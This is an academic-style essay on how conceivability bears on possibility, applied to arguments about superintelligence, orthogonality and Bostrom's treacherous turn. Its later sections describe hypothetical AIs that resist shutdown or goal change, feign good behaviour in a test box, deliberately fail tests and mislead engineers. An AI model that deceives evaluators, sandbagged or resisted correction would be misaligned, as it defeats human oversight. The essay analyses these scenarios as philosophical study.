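According to Goldbach's conjecture, every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 28 is 5 + 23. Nobody has found an accepted proof or a counterexample. Mathematical truths could not have been otherwise, so either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. Yet both are prima facie negatively conceivable, because a careful person cannot rule out either one.

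We can imagine people proving or disproving Goldbach's conjecture without imagining the conjecture itself to be true or false. *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* quotes an example from the philosopher Peter Kung, who imagines receiving the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics, for proving the conjecture, and can just as easily imagine disproving it. In the scene he imagines, people have evidence about the conjecture, but that evidence could be mistaken. To imagine the conjecture being false in Yablo's sense, we would have to imagine a particular even number and see that no two primes add up to it, and nobody knows how to do that.

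The example therefore refutes the claim that whatever we can't rule out is possible, but it doesn't refute the claim that whatever is positively conceivable is possible. Ideal negative conceivability probably still implies possibility too, because better reasoning might settle the question. A counterexample would be a mathematical truth that no possible reasoner could establish. Both it and its negation would be ideally negatively conceivable, even though the negation would be impossible. Chalmers doubts that there are any clear cases.

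### Water without hydrogen

In the examples so far, more reasoning would expose the mistake, but Saul Kripke found cases in which it would not. Suppose someone imagines lakes and rivers full of a clear, drinkable liquid whose molecules contain no hydrogen, and reports having imagined water that is not H₂O. Kripke would say that this person has imagined a different liquid that resembles water. "Water" is our name for a substance that chemists have found to be H₂O, and it still refers to that substance when we talk about how things might have been. Wright (2018) states in *Counter Conceivability Again* that if "water" rigidly designates a chemical kind (picks out the same kind in every possible situation) and water is H₂O, then water is necessarily H₂O.

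The same reasoning applies to the planet Venus, which people once knew as Hesperus when they saw it in the evening and as Phosphorus when they saw it in the morning. Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner (2007), in *The Epistemology of Modality*, an encyclopedia entry revised in 2021, set out Kripke's inference in three steps:

1. If Hesperus is Phosphorus, then Hesperus is necessarily Phosphorus. (Kripke thought that we can know this by philosophical analysis.)
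2. Hesperus is Phosphorus. (Astronomers discovered this.)
3. So Hesperus is necessarily Phosphorus.

Before the discovery that Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same planet, people could coherently imagine one body in the evening sky and another in the morning sky, and nobody could have shown by reasoning alone that this was the wrong way to imagine Hesperus and Phosphorus. The same problem can arise with an ordinary object such as a wooden table. If the table's material is essential to it, someone who tries to imagine it made of ice has imagined a different table that resembles it.

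What the person pictures in these cases may well be possible. There could have been a liquid that looks like water and contains no hydrogen, but it is a mistake to describe that liquid as water. Chalmers (2002) distinguishes two ways of thinking about such a case. If we suppose that our own lakes turn out to contain the other liquid, we should conclude that water is not H₂O. If we take it as known that our lakes contain H₂O, and ask what would have been true if they had contained the other liquid instead, we should say that there would have been no water in them. "Water is not H₂O" is conceivable in the first way but not in the second, and only the second bears on whether water itself could have lacked hydrogen.

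Wright thinks that Kripke relies on the link between conceivability and possibility, although philosophers often cite Kripke as having broken it. On Wright's reading, Kripke assumes that a genuinely clear and distinct conception of a situation establishes that the situation is possible, and so a clear conception of the opposite counts against any claim that something is necessary. Wright calls this the Counter-Conceivability Principle. If he is right, Kripke's examples do not refute the inference from conceivability to possibility, but anyone who uses it needs to know enough about the actual world to correctly describe what they have imagined.

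### Van Inwagen and transparent iron

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen doubts that we manage to conceive of very much. In a 1998 paper he grants that we know everyday possibilities, such as that a table could have been two feet to the left of where it is, or that John F. Kennedy could have died of natural causes. But he denies that we can know, without something like divine revelation, that there could be a perfect being, that a person could exist without any material things, or that there could be a three-inch-thick sheet of solid iron that is transparent to visible light.

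In *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri reduce his argument to two premises. The first is that we can learn for ourselves that something non-actual is possible only by imagining it in as much detail as Yablo requires. The second is that we can't imagine far-fetched cases in that much detail. It follows that we don't know that such cases are possible.

For example, we can imagine a scientist who accepts a Nobel Prize for discovering transparent iron, thanks her supporters and holds up something that looks like a chunk of glass. Van Inwagen says that we have then imagined a world, but not one that contains transparent iron. Whether light could pass through solid iron depends on how the atoms are arranged and how they interact with light, and we have imagined only how the chunk looks. He says that to imagine transparent iron, we would need to work at the level of detail that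 physicists use when they try to explain superconductivity. *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) explains why this detail matters on Yablo's account. What we imagine has to rule out alternatives in which the claim of possibility is false, and the scene we imagined doesn't rule out that the chunk is glass.

His other well-known example is a naturally purple cow. Philosophers readily say such a cow is possible, but hardly any have asked whether a cow's body could make a purple pigment, or whether genes for producing it and placing it in the coat could fit into DNA that is still cow DNA.

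Van Inwagen thinks we should withhold judgement on whether transparent iron or purple cows are possible. Mallozzi and colleagues describe how he compares judgements about possibility to eyesight, which is reliable at ordinary distances and gets worse as objects recede. We shouldn't trust our eyes about a speck on the horizon, but that doesn't make them useless.

### How much detail is enough?

Heimir Geirsson replied in 2005 that van Inwagen's standard would rule out knowledge that van Inwagen himself thinks we have. To know that Kennedy could have died of natural causes, we would have to imagine the later history of the United States, including whether Jackie Kennedy would still have married Aristotle Onassis and what the wedding would have been like. To know that the table could have stood elsewhere, we might have to imagine its molecules. Nobody does this, but it would be absurd to conclude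 that we don't know the table could have stood elsewhere.

The reply succeeds against a demand for complete detail, but the arrangement of atoms matters to whether iron could be transparent, while the Onassis wedding is irrelevant to how Kennedy could have died. *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* allows for this difference by granting that the claim about the table seems certain, that a question about the wedding seems irrelevant, and that the question about cow DNA is unsettling. A defender of conceivability therefore needs a way to tell which details can be left open, and Yablo's remark about the tiger's stripes doesn't provide one.

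Geirsson proposes that imagining something always gives us some justification for thinking it possible, which grows as we fill in relevant details and disappears if we find contrary evidence. This is hard to accept, because imagining a prize for disproving Goldbach's conjecture gives us no reason to think that the conjecture could be false. Another critic, Péter Hartl, argues that the sceptic must find a specific reason to reject each claim of possibility. That may be fair once someone has imagined a world that verifies the claim, but van Inwagen doubts that anyone has done this for the claim that purple cows are possible.

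Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri attack an earlier step, where Yablo's test draws on the idea that something is possible just when it is true in some possible world. A possible world, in this sense, settles every question. They find it far from obvious that such worlds exist. Ordinary talk of possibility might commit us only to less specific possibilities, none of them fully specific, just as time might consist of stretches without any indivisible instants. They also see no reason why we should have to learn about possibilities through such worlds, even if the worlds exist.

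Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri prefer a test from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. We suppose that a claim is true and use what we know to work out what else would then be true. If we keep reaching a contradiction, we judge the claim impossible. If we reach none, and this isn't because we searched badly, we judge it possible. *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* raises the problem of how far we have to look. Someone who knows no physics will never derive a contradiction from the supposition that iron is transparent, even if there is one, and van Inwagen can ask for the cow's genes here too. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri end up defending a thesis that is weaker than van Inwagen's but, in their view, strong enough to support his warning about arguments that rest on far-fetched possibilities.

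Peter Hawke defends van Inwagen in *Van Inwagen's modal skepticism* and tries to say which claims we can justify. Roughly, an imagined scenario supports a disputed claim if the claim follows from less controversial claims that are true in the scenario. The weak point is that separate possibilities don't always combine. A ball could be red all over or green all over, but not both at once. A more impressive scenario is likely to combine more possibilities, and someone has to check that they are compatible.

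### Possibility by likeness to actual things

Some philosophers start from actual things instead of imagined ones. Vallicella gives the simplest case in *Notes on Van Inwagen on Modal Epistemology*. If I see that the cat has escaped into the backyard, I know that its escape is possible, because whatever is actual is possible. To reason from what has happened to what else is possible, we need some further rule.

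Sonia Roca-Royes proposed such a rule in 2017, and *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* illustrates it as follows. John is human and bald. Jack is also human, so he could be bald too, even if he has a full head of hair. In general, if one thing has features F and G, and another has F, then the second could have G. F has to be an intrinsic feature, one that concerns what the thing is like in itself.

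Three assumptions guide the choice of F. The first is that laws of nature connect a thing's intrinsic features to what it can do or undergo. The second is that nature is uniform. The third is that the fewer actual things we know of that have both F and G, the more specific F has to be. There are plenty of bald humans, so being human is specific enough. If only one person had ever been bald, we would need a much closer resemblance before drawing the conclusion about Jack.

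Roca-Royes accepts that her method is limited. She thinks it can show that Gandhi could have been born a day earlier, if the embryo already existed, but not a year earlier. *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* tries to extend the method by combining similarity with imagination. We start from an uncontroversial case and imagine a series of cases, each slightly different from the last. Our confidence tends to fall as we move further from the first case. For the purple cow, the nearest precedent in the essay is the mandrill, a primate with bright skin that ranges from red to blue. The comparison makes a purple cow somewhat more credible but doesn't prove that one is possible.

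This approach strongly supports the claim that human-level intelligence is physically possible, since human brains exist under the actual laws of nature. Its support for the claim that an artificial system could have such intelligence depends on how closely the system resembles a brain. The uncontested examples of human-level general intelligence are all human brains, so by Roca-Royes's third assumption the features the system shares with them should be fairly specific. A detailed brain emulation has many of these features. A program organised very differently has fewer, so its designers would need other evidence, such as what similar programs can already do.

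We have no actual example of intelligence far above the human level across most tasks to show that it is possible. Chess programs offer some support, since they far surpass people at a single task, but chess only distantly resembles most intellectual work. We could instead argue by small steps, from an average person to a gifted one, then to someone slightly more gifted than anyone who has lived, and so on. Joshua Rasmussen has proposed that if a scenario differs from a possible one only in degree, it is possible too. As a principle about physical possibility this would be false, because a series of small steps can reach a limit that wasn't apparent at the start. A spacecraft, for example, can keep going a little faster, but never faster than light.

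Confidence can also fall over a series of steps even when no single step is doubtful. Someone who is 99% confident of each step, given the one before, should be only about 37% confident of the hundredth. The 99% figure is invented, but the example shows why someone can accept every small step without having to be confident of the last.

### From conceivable to probable

A successful conceivability argument can by itself establish at most metaphysical possibility. Even this requires that we could fill in the relevant details without contradiction, that our words correctly describe the situation we imagined, and that this demanding kind of conceivability entails possibility. On Yablo's more modest view, conceivability provides only fallible evidence of possibility. The argument can still be useful, because a single genuinely possible case refutes a claim that no such case is possible.

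A stronger conclusion requires more premises, and conceiving of the thing more vividly doesn't supply them. The table lists what someone would have to show about transparent iron.

| Conclusion | What someone would need to show |
|---|---|
| Metaphysically possible | There could have been a transparent solid that really was iron |
| Physically possible | Under the actual laws of nature, some arrangement of iron atoms lets visible light through |
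| Practically possible | People can produce that arrangement with the means available to them |
| Probable by a given date | Someone is likely to want it, find a method and finish the work in time |

Showing that something is physically possible, and not just metaphysically possible, requires evidence about the laws of nature, because we can easily conceive of things that break them. A few philosophers would dispute this distinction. Mallozzi and colleagues mention Sydney Shoemaker, who holds that metaphysical and physical possibility coincide. If he is right, proving that something is metaphysically possible also proves that the laws of nature allow it. But conceivability would then be a much poorer guide to metaphysical possibility, since it would have to track those laws.

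For superintelligence, the premise about physical possibility would be that the laws of nature allow a system far more intelligent than people, and the premise about practical possibility would be that people, or machines they build, can find and construct one. To estimate a probability, we would also need evidence about how hard the work is, how the gains change from one generation of machines to the next, and whether anyone will stop the process. We can conceive of a machine whose successors keep improving and of one whose successors stall after two generations. Both may be possible, but our ability to conceive of them doesn't show which is more likely.

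## Imagined machines in arguments about real ones

An imagined machine can be useful in an argument even if nobody expects it to be built. How realistic it needs to be depends on its purpose in the argument.

People sometimes use imagined machines to rebut claims of impossibility. If a critic says that the idea of a machine designing a better machine is contradictory, one coherent description of such a machine is enough to answer the claim. If the critic says instead that the laws of nature forbid it, one description is still enough, but the machine described must also obey those laws.

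An imagined machine can also show that two properties need not occur together. If even one brilliant and cruel machine is possible, great intelligence doesn't always bring kindness. But it is hard to be sure that the machine we imagine really has both properties. Calling a piece of glass "transparent iron" doesn't make it iron, and calling an imagined machine brilliant doesn't make it brilliant.

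Of the uses of an imagined case, suggesting a hypothesis depends least on whether the case is conceivable, because even an impossible case can do it. Albert Einstein recalled that at sixteen he imagined chasing a beam of light at its own speed. His theory of relativity later ruled this out, but the puzzle helped him find the theory. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) describe an example from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, in which a computer's goal is to play chess as well as possible. It works out that it will do better with more computing power, a secure supply of electricity and its own survival. The story suggests that a real system might also try to protect itself, but we can find out only by giving one a task and seeing whether it interferes when somebody tries to switch it off.

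Conceivability is least useful as support for a probability. An imagined case can correct someone who put the chance at zero because the thing seemed impossible, but it isn't evidence of how much higher the chance should be.

### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known imagined machine in this debate is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maker. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he wrote that it "seems perfectly possible" to have a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as it can, and which resists any attempt to change that goal. In the same passage, he found nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity. Later in the paper, he suggested that a well-meaning team might create the paperclip machine by making a big mistake in designing its goals. The machine would turn first the Earth and then growing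 portions of space into paperclip factories.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, used imagined machines of this kind to support a general claim, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. The name comes from a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, on which almost every point represents a logically possible agent. The argument is short:

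1. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.
2. An intelligent search for good plans can serve any goal.
3. So a high level of intelligence does not restrict an agent's final goal.

Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

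If the paperclip maximiser is coherent, intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that a superintelligence would care about people. But this single example doesn't establish the whole orthogonality thesis, which covers almost every pairing of intelligence and goal. The general claim depends on step 2. A traditional chess program illustrates that step on a small scale, since it searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. If a programmer reverses the scores, the same search selects moves that lead towards a loss. The paperclip story doesn't address whether engineers could swap the goals of a generally intelligent system so easily.

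One objection to the thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is right and therefore want to do it. The objection fails if Hume was right that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Without relying on Hume, Bostrom points out that a strong enough desire might override whatever motivation moral beliefs bring, and that an agent might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring such beliefs.

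Bostrom also separates intelligence from richer notions of rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on a future Tuesday. When planning ahead, the man prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational. The man could still be an excellent planner, though, and by Bostrom's definition he would then be highly intelligent.

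The orthogonality thesis does not show which goals real systems are likely to have. Bostrom notes that it concerns logical possibility and does not imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy in practice. Developers do not choose goals at random. Suppose, for illustration, that only one of a thousand possible goals is safe. The thesis could be true whether developers chose blindly, with a 0.1% chance of a safe machine, or aimed for the safe goal and succeeded nine times in ten.

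Bostrom suggests three other ways to predict what a superintelligence would do. We might know what goals its designers want to give it and whether they are competent enough to do so. If the machine is an emulation of a human brain, it might inherit that person's motives. We might also work out which instrumental goals, such as staying in existence or keeping its present final goals, would help it achieve almost any final goal. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents would share such instrumental goals. The thesis concerns what would be useful to an agent that already has a final goal, so we can't use it to predict what that final goal will be.

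Bostrom adds that it would be easier to build an AI that counts the grains of sand on a beach than one with human-like values. This is a claim about engineering, and it may well be true, but being able to imagine the sand counter doesn't support it. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the way people switch between claims about theoretical possibility and claims about engineering. It treats the claim about possibility as modest and easy to defend, and argues that moving from it to a stronger claim exaggerates the chance of hostile AI.

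### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis on one reading, but deny that it can do its usual job in the argument that AI poses an existential risk, which they understand as a risk of human extinction. They set out the argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
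3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They call premise 1 the singularity claim and take "intelligence" in it to mean general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. In premise 2, they take the word to mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

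Using a single meaning of "intelligence" in both premises creates a different problem. If both concern general intelligence, premise 2 looks doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, and a superintelligence should be able to do so too. If both concern instrumental intelligence, it is unclear why the machine would be dangerous. Existing chess programs play far better than any human, but they have no information about the world beyond the board. To become a threat, such a program would have to step outside the game and think about electricity supplies or its opponent's weaknesses. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can do this would not also consider whether its goal was worth pursuing.

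Müller and Cannon use the example of an imagined Go-playing machine, AlphaGo+++. Defenders of the risk argument expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this distinction is arbitrary.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. In his view, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, but while deciding, it would still judge each goal by how many paperclips would result. Keeping the paperclip goal will usually lead to more paperclips, so the machine will usually keep it.

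Häggström imagines an exception, in which a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it agrees, the captor will make and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The maximiser works out that agreeing leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its own goal.

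Häggström answers the Go example by distinguishing between considering a thought and concluding that it is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider the thought that killing all humans has negative utility. But if "negative utility" means "fewer wins at Go" to that machine, the thought is false, all else being equal, and greater intelligence would help the machine see this. Similarly, a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

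He concedes that much of this reasoning would fail if three disputed claims were all true: that there is an objective morality, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and that knowing it compels the agent to act on it. He doubts they are, and adds that even then people might not be safe. If the correct morality were to maximise pleasure, for example, a superintelligence might have reason to replace human brains with matter arranged to feel more pleasure per kilogram.

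Häggström seems right that a machine could understand every ethical argument and still not act on any of them, so general intelligence does not automatically make the orthogonality thesis false. His answer to the biologist Patrik Lindenfors is weaker. Lindenfors had asked why a paperclip maximiser could not come to see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips, and Häggström said that a machine that changed its goal for this reason would never have been a paperclip maximiser. He later acknowledged that this answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

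The answer makes the maximiser's persistence true by definition. It describes how a machine with one fixed final goal would behave, but doesn't establish whether engineers will ever produce one. Bostrom's 2003 argument that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly has a similar condition. He wrote that it applies to a system with a clearly identified top goal, and that humans may not have one.

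The strength of premise 1 also matters. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a forum post about the paper, one of its two authors restated the premise with "possible" in place of "a realistic prospect". If superintelligence is merely possible and could have a harmful goal, it follows only that a disaster is possible. Häggström counts any nonzero probability of disaster as a risk, which is a very low standard, so he thinks the conclusion holds unless we are certain that morality would restrain the machine. He estimates the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at roughly 10%, but he bases this on a book-length argument and not on the paperclip case.

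### The space of possible minds

Bostrom's graph simplifies an older idea. In a 1984 essay on the structure of the space of possible minds, the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman proposed that we stop looking for a single line between things with minds and things without them. He wanted researchers to survey the many ways behaving systems resemble and differ from one another, and he expected to find many separate divisions, not a smooth scale.

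Later writers have used the space mainly to emphasise how little of it humans occupy. Bostrom remarks that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us but are close neighbours among all logically possible minds. Chalmers made a similar point in *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, a public conversation with the philosopher Daniel Dennett published by the editor John Brockman (2019). Chalmers estimated that about a hundred billion humans and 10^29 animals, mostly worms, have lived, and said that all their minds fill only a tiny corner of the space.

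The size of the space of possible minds is a good reason not to assume that an artificial mind would resemble ours. It is weaker evidence that the space contains minds far more intelligent than ours, because most of the minds in it could be no more capable than ours, even if they work in unfamiliar ways. We also can't infer from its size whether engineers can get from one region to another. Chalmers expects the space to be explored through learning, artificial evolution and eventually AI systems that design other AI systems.

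The technology writer Kevin Kelly raised a different problem in a 2017 essay on what he called the myth of a superhuman AI. He objected to picturing intelligence as a ladder, with insects near the bottom, humans higher up and superintelligence higher still. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that different minds are good at different things. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which few people could do. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning.

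Even if intelligence has several dimensions, we can still rank some minds above others. Suppose we score three minds on memory and planning. The first gets 9 and 3, the second 4 and 8, and the third 10 and 9. We can't rank the first two until we decide how much memory matters compared with planning, but the third is ahead of both whatever we decide. Häggström uses this kind of comparison when he says that increasing an agent's intelligence should mean improving it on at least one dimension without making it worse on any other. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine also doesn't need a single scale, since it requires the machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity.

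Kelly's objection is stronger against claims that treat intelligence as a single quantity, because a machine may be ahead in one ability and behind in another. Müller and Cannon likewise doubt that either intelligence or goals can be ordered along one dimension. Chalmers's argument doesn't need an overall score because it relies on a single self-amplifying capacity.

### Chiang's comparison with Anselm

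The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang discussed general ability in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", a 2021 essay in *The New Yorker*. In a passage quoted by the technology site The Mac Observer, he asks how far anyone can optimise a system for every possible situation at once, including ones it has never encountered. He presumes that some improvement is possible, but says that an intelligence explosion implies "essentially no limit" to it. The moderate singularity that Chalmers defends does not imply this, though an explosion that goes on forever would.

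Chiang also compared Good's reasoning with a famous argument for the existence of God, which Anselm of Canterbury gave in the eleventh century. Anselm's ontological argument goes roughly like this:

1. God is, by definition, a being than which we can conceive nothing greater.
2. A being that exists in reality is greater than one that exists only in the mind.
3. So God exists in reality, since otherwise we could conceive of something greater.

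Many critics of the ontological argument say that defining God does not guarantee that anything fits the definition. Chiang suspects that Good makes a similar mistake, because Good begins by defining an ultraintelligent machine and concludes that there would be an intelligence explosion.

Unlike Anselm, who inferred from his definition that God exists, Good inferred from his only what would happen if there were an ultraintelligent machine. He gave separate reasons for expecting that people could build one. His conditional claim is not trivial, because it concerns what the machine could do next. The corresponding claim about God would be that if something fits Anselm's definition, it exists, which is trivial and which hardly anyone would dispute.

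The comparison works better against the part of Good's reasoning that infers a machine's design ability from its definition. The inference is legitimate, but the hard question then becomes whether any real machine will meet that definition.

Chalmers defines a series of ever more intelligent machines. The parallel would be closest if someone treated such a definition as a reason to think the series will exist. Chalmers avoids this mistake by relying on the proportionality thesis, but Good gave no comparable reason when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

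The Mac Observer sums up the comparison by saying that the singularity probably won't happen. That does not follow, since a bad argument for a claim is not evidence against it. But Chiang also examines the implicit assumptions behind the idea that programs could keep designing better versions of themselves indefinitely, according to Olsen in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*.

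### Possible, likely and wise

Chalmers and Dennett held their conversation in Brooklyn in March 2019, before an audience of more than 1,200. Brockman, who moderated, had billed it as a debate about whether superintelligence is impossible. Chalmers argued that it is possible, and Dennett said he disagreed with almost nothing Chalmers had said, although he would put the emphasis elsewhere.

Dennett compared many imagined AI projects to a bridge across the Atlantic. Such a bridge is possible, he said, but nobody will build it even in a thousand years, because it would cost too much and would be foolish. He also said that conscious AI is possible in principle, since we are conscious and are ourselves "robots made of robots made of robots". But he did not expect to see it, partly because we already have plenty of conscious agents and the ones we made would not be as good.

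Chalmers and Dennett made fairly similar forecasts for the near future. Chalmers did not expect superintelligence within fifty years or human-level general intelligence within twenty, though he thought human-level AI might arrive this century. Dennett stressed the difficulty more. He estimated that IBM's question-answering system Watson was less than one per cent of the way to an intelligent, conscious AI. He said that making it into an autonomous agent would take many person-centuries of work, and that nobody yet knew how to do it.

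Dennett and Chalmers disagreed more sharply about whether people would choose to build autonomous systems. Dennett wanted "smart tools" rather than artificial colleagues, and he worried that people would hand important decisions to tools that cannot take responsibility for them. He also feared that people would lose skills by depending on machines, as some can no longer read maps. Chalmers called keeping AI as a tool a beautiful vision but doubted that it was realistic. He pointed out that navigation software began by suggesting routes to a human driver, and then Tesla added a button that lets the car follow the route itself. He expected competition in finance, science and war to push people toward autonomous systems too.

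Consciousness mattered less to this disagreement than Dennett's opening remarks suggested. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had sent in a question asking whether some programs might fall between tools and conscious entities, pursuing goals in the real world very competently without being conscious. Dennett agreed that very intelligent systems could lack consciousness in any interesting sense, so not all of his reasons for not expecting conscious AI count against superintelligence. Chalmers said that a system counts as autonomous if it has a wide variety of goals and the power to achieve them, whether or not it is conscious.

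MindBlog's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (2019) reproduces part of a comment by the philosopher Andy Clark, who thought that Chalmers and Dennett had mainly discussed "passive AI minds", systems that learn from large data sets and optimise for an objective that people impose from outside. Chalmers worried about choosing such objectives badly. If we told a machine to make people happy and it measured happiness by smiles, he said, it might go around plastering smiles on everyone. Dennett expected us to have less control if engineers let systems evolve and learn from the bottom up, because we would not decide how much autonomy they had. He did not think this was close, but he said that if Chalmers was right about the pressures towards autonomy, "we're in for a very bad future indeed".

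## Danaher's objection to low standards of possibility

People also use imagined machines to set evidence aside. Suppose engineers test a machine many times and it always behaves well. Someone can reply that a hostile machine might behave just as well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. The reply describes only a possibility, yet it seems to stop all the good results from counting as evidence that the machine is safe. John Danaher, then a lecturer in law in Galway, asked in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) what modal standard the debate should use, meaning how much support a claim about what is possible needs before it can count in an argument. He approached the question through a debate about God.

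### Sceptical theism

The problem of evil is the argument that suffering counts against the existence of a God who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. Many versions start from suffering that seems pointless. The philosopher William Rowe's example is a fawn that burns to death in a forest fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* gives the argument roughly as follows:

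1. If God exists, God permits an evil only when permitting it is necessary for some greater good, or to prevent something worse.
2. Permitting at least one evil is not necessary for either purpose.
3. So God does not exist.

Rowe and others defend premise 2 by arguing that we have thought hard about cases like the fawn's and can't find any good that the suffering serves, so there probably isn't one. Philosophers call this a "noseeum" inference, after a biting insect usually too small to see.

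Sceptical theists agree that we can't find a good that would justify God in allowing certain evils, but deny that this is a reason to think there is none. Stephen Wykstra, who revived the view in 1984, argued that failing to see something is evidence that it isn't there only if we would probably have seen it if it were. If a doctor drops a needle on the floor, looks it over and declares it free of bacteria, we shouldn't believe the doctor, because a contaminated needle would look the same. Wykstra thought we are as badly placed to see God's reasons as an infant is to judge its parents' plans.

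Michael Bergmann, another sceptical theist, says we have no good reason to think that the goods we know of are representative of all the goods there are. Similarly, a gardener who has grown only habaneros can't say when hot peppers in general flower. Bergmann doesn't claim that the goods we know of are unrepresentative, and he thinks atheists should accept his point too.

Critics reply that this doubt is hard to limit to God's reasons for permitting suffering. Danaher describes someone who finds a small child in the woods, tied to a tree and bleeding to death. Almost everyone would say the person should help. But a sceptical theist who believes that God permits suffering only for good reasons has to allow that the child's suffering may serve some greater good, and that helping may prevent it. Other critics argue that if God may have reasons we can't grasp, these may include reasons to deceive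 us, so believers can't rely on what God has told them.

Some sceptical theists reply that God has commanded them to help people, which settles what to do even if they can't see the whole plan. Others say that God's leaving an evil possible, rather than the evil itself, may serve the greater good. A parent who lets a child risk a bad mark may be teaching responsibility, though the bad mark itself does no good. Danaher doesn't say who is right. He is interested in how people who adopt a doubt to answer one objection may find that it undermines other beliefs they want to keep.

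### The treacherous turn

Danaher sees a similar pattern in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, that it could have almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis), and that most goals would give it reason to acquire resources that people depend on. Humanity could then quickly go extinct. The obvious reply from critics is that engineers could keep the machine in a "box", a closed environment that simulates real situations, and release it only after it had behaved well in many trials.

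In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book, Bostrom tells a story about how this could go wrong. Driverless trucks and military drones cause some fatal accidents, but fewer as their software gets smarter. People conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. A research team then tests a much more general system in a closed environment, gets excellent results and lets it out, with disastrous consequences. Bostrom's explanation is that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". He calls this change the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak but, once it is strong enough, begins without warning to pursue its own goals at our expense.

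In the simplest version, the machine behaves well so that it will be released. Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly, since a machine might also deliberately fail some of the harder tests to avoid alarming anyone with its abilities. If it expected the engineers to build a successor with similar goals, it might even malfunction in a way that gave them false confidence in the next design, and let them shut it down.

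In one version, the AI doesn't deceive anyone during the tests. Its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. While its abilities are limited, the best it can do is to be helpful and make money. Later it becomes intelligent enough to work out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully. The tests were accurate about the early machine, but the engineers were wrong to assume that a more capable machine with the same goal would behave the same way.

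Danaher compares Bostrom to sceptical theists because both reject an inference from how things seem to how they are. Rowe infers that some suffering is pointless because it seems pointless, and Bostrom's critics infer that a machine is safe because its behaviour seems safe. Sceptical theists and Bostrom both reply that a far more intelligent being may have plans we can't detect.

Danaher lists three differences:

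- God is supposed to be maximally intelligent and powerful, while a superintelligence would only be far above us.
- God is supposed to have created the whole universe, so everything in it is some evidence of God's intentions. A superintelligence would not have made most of what we observe.
- Sceptical theists question whether apparent evil is real, while Bostrom questions whether apparent goodness is.

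Danaher also accepts that the harmful effects of Bostrom's doubt are narrower, because belief in a possible treacherous turn mainly affects how a person deals with AI systems, while belief in God affects how a person understands nearly everything. He thinks the effects could still be large, and that they support one of two opposite conclusions.

### Too absurd to accept?

One conclusion is a *reductio ad absurdum*, which rejects an idea because it has absurd consequences. If the treacherous turn commits us to absurd beliefs, we should abandon or revise it. Danaher offers two reasons to think that it does commit us to such beliefs.

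Danaher first points out that people successfully rely on past performance when dealing with present technology. If a machine can hide its intelligence, they would have to distrust even the systems they already use. In 2015, he asked whether Google's self-driving car or IBM's Watson might already be superintelligent and waiting to act.

His other reason is that Bostrom's doubt seems to be a restricted form of Hume's scepticism about induction. Hume argued that we can't infer that the sun will rise tomorrow merely because it has always risen before. We may find no flaw in his reasoning, but we rightly ignore it in everyday life. Danaher suggests we might treat the treacherous turn the same way. He complains that the debate has an "absurdly low modal standard" that gives great practical importance to outlandish, merely possible scenarios.

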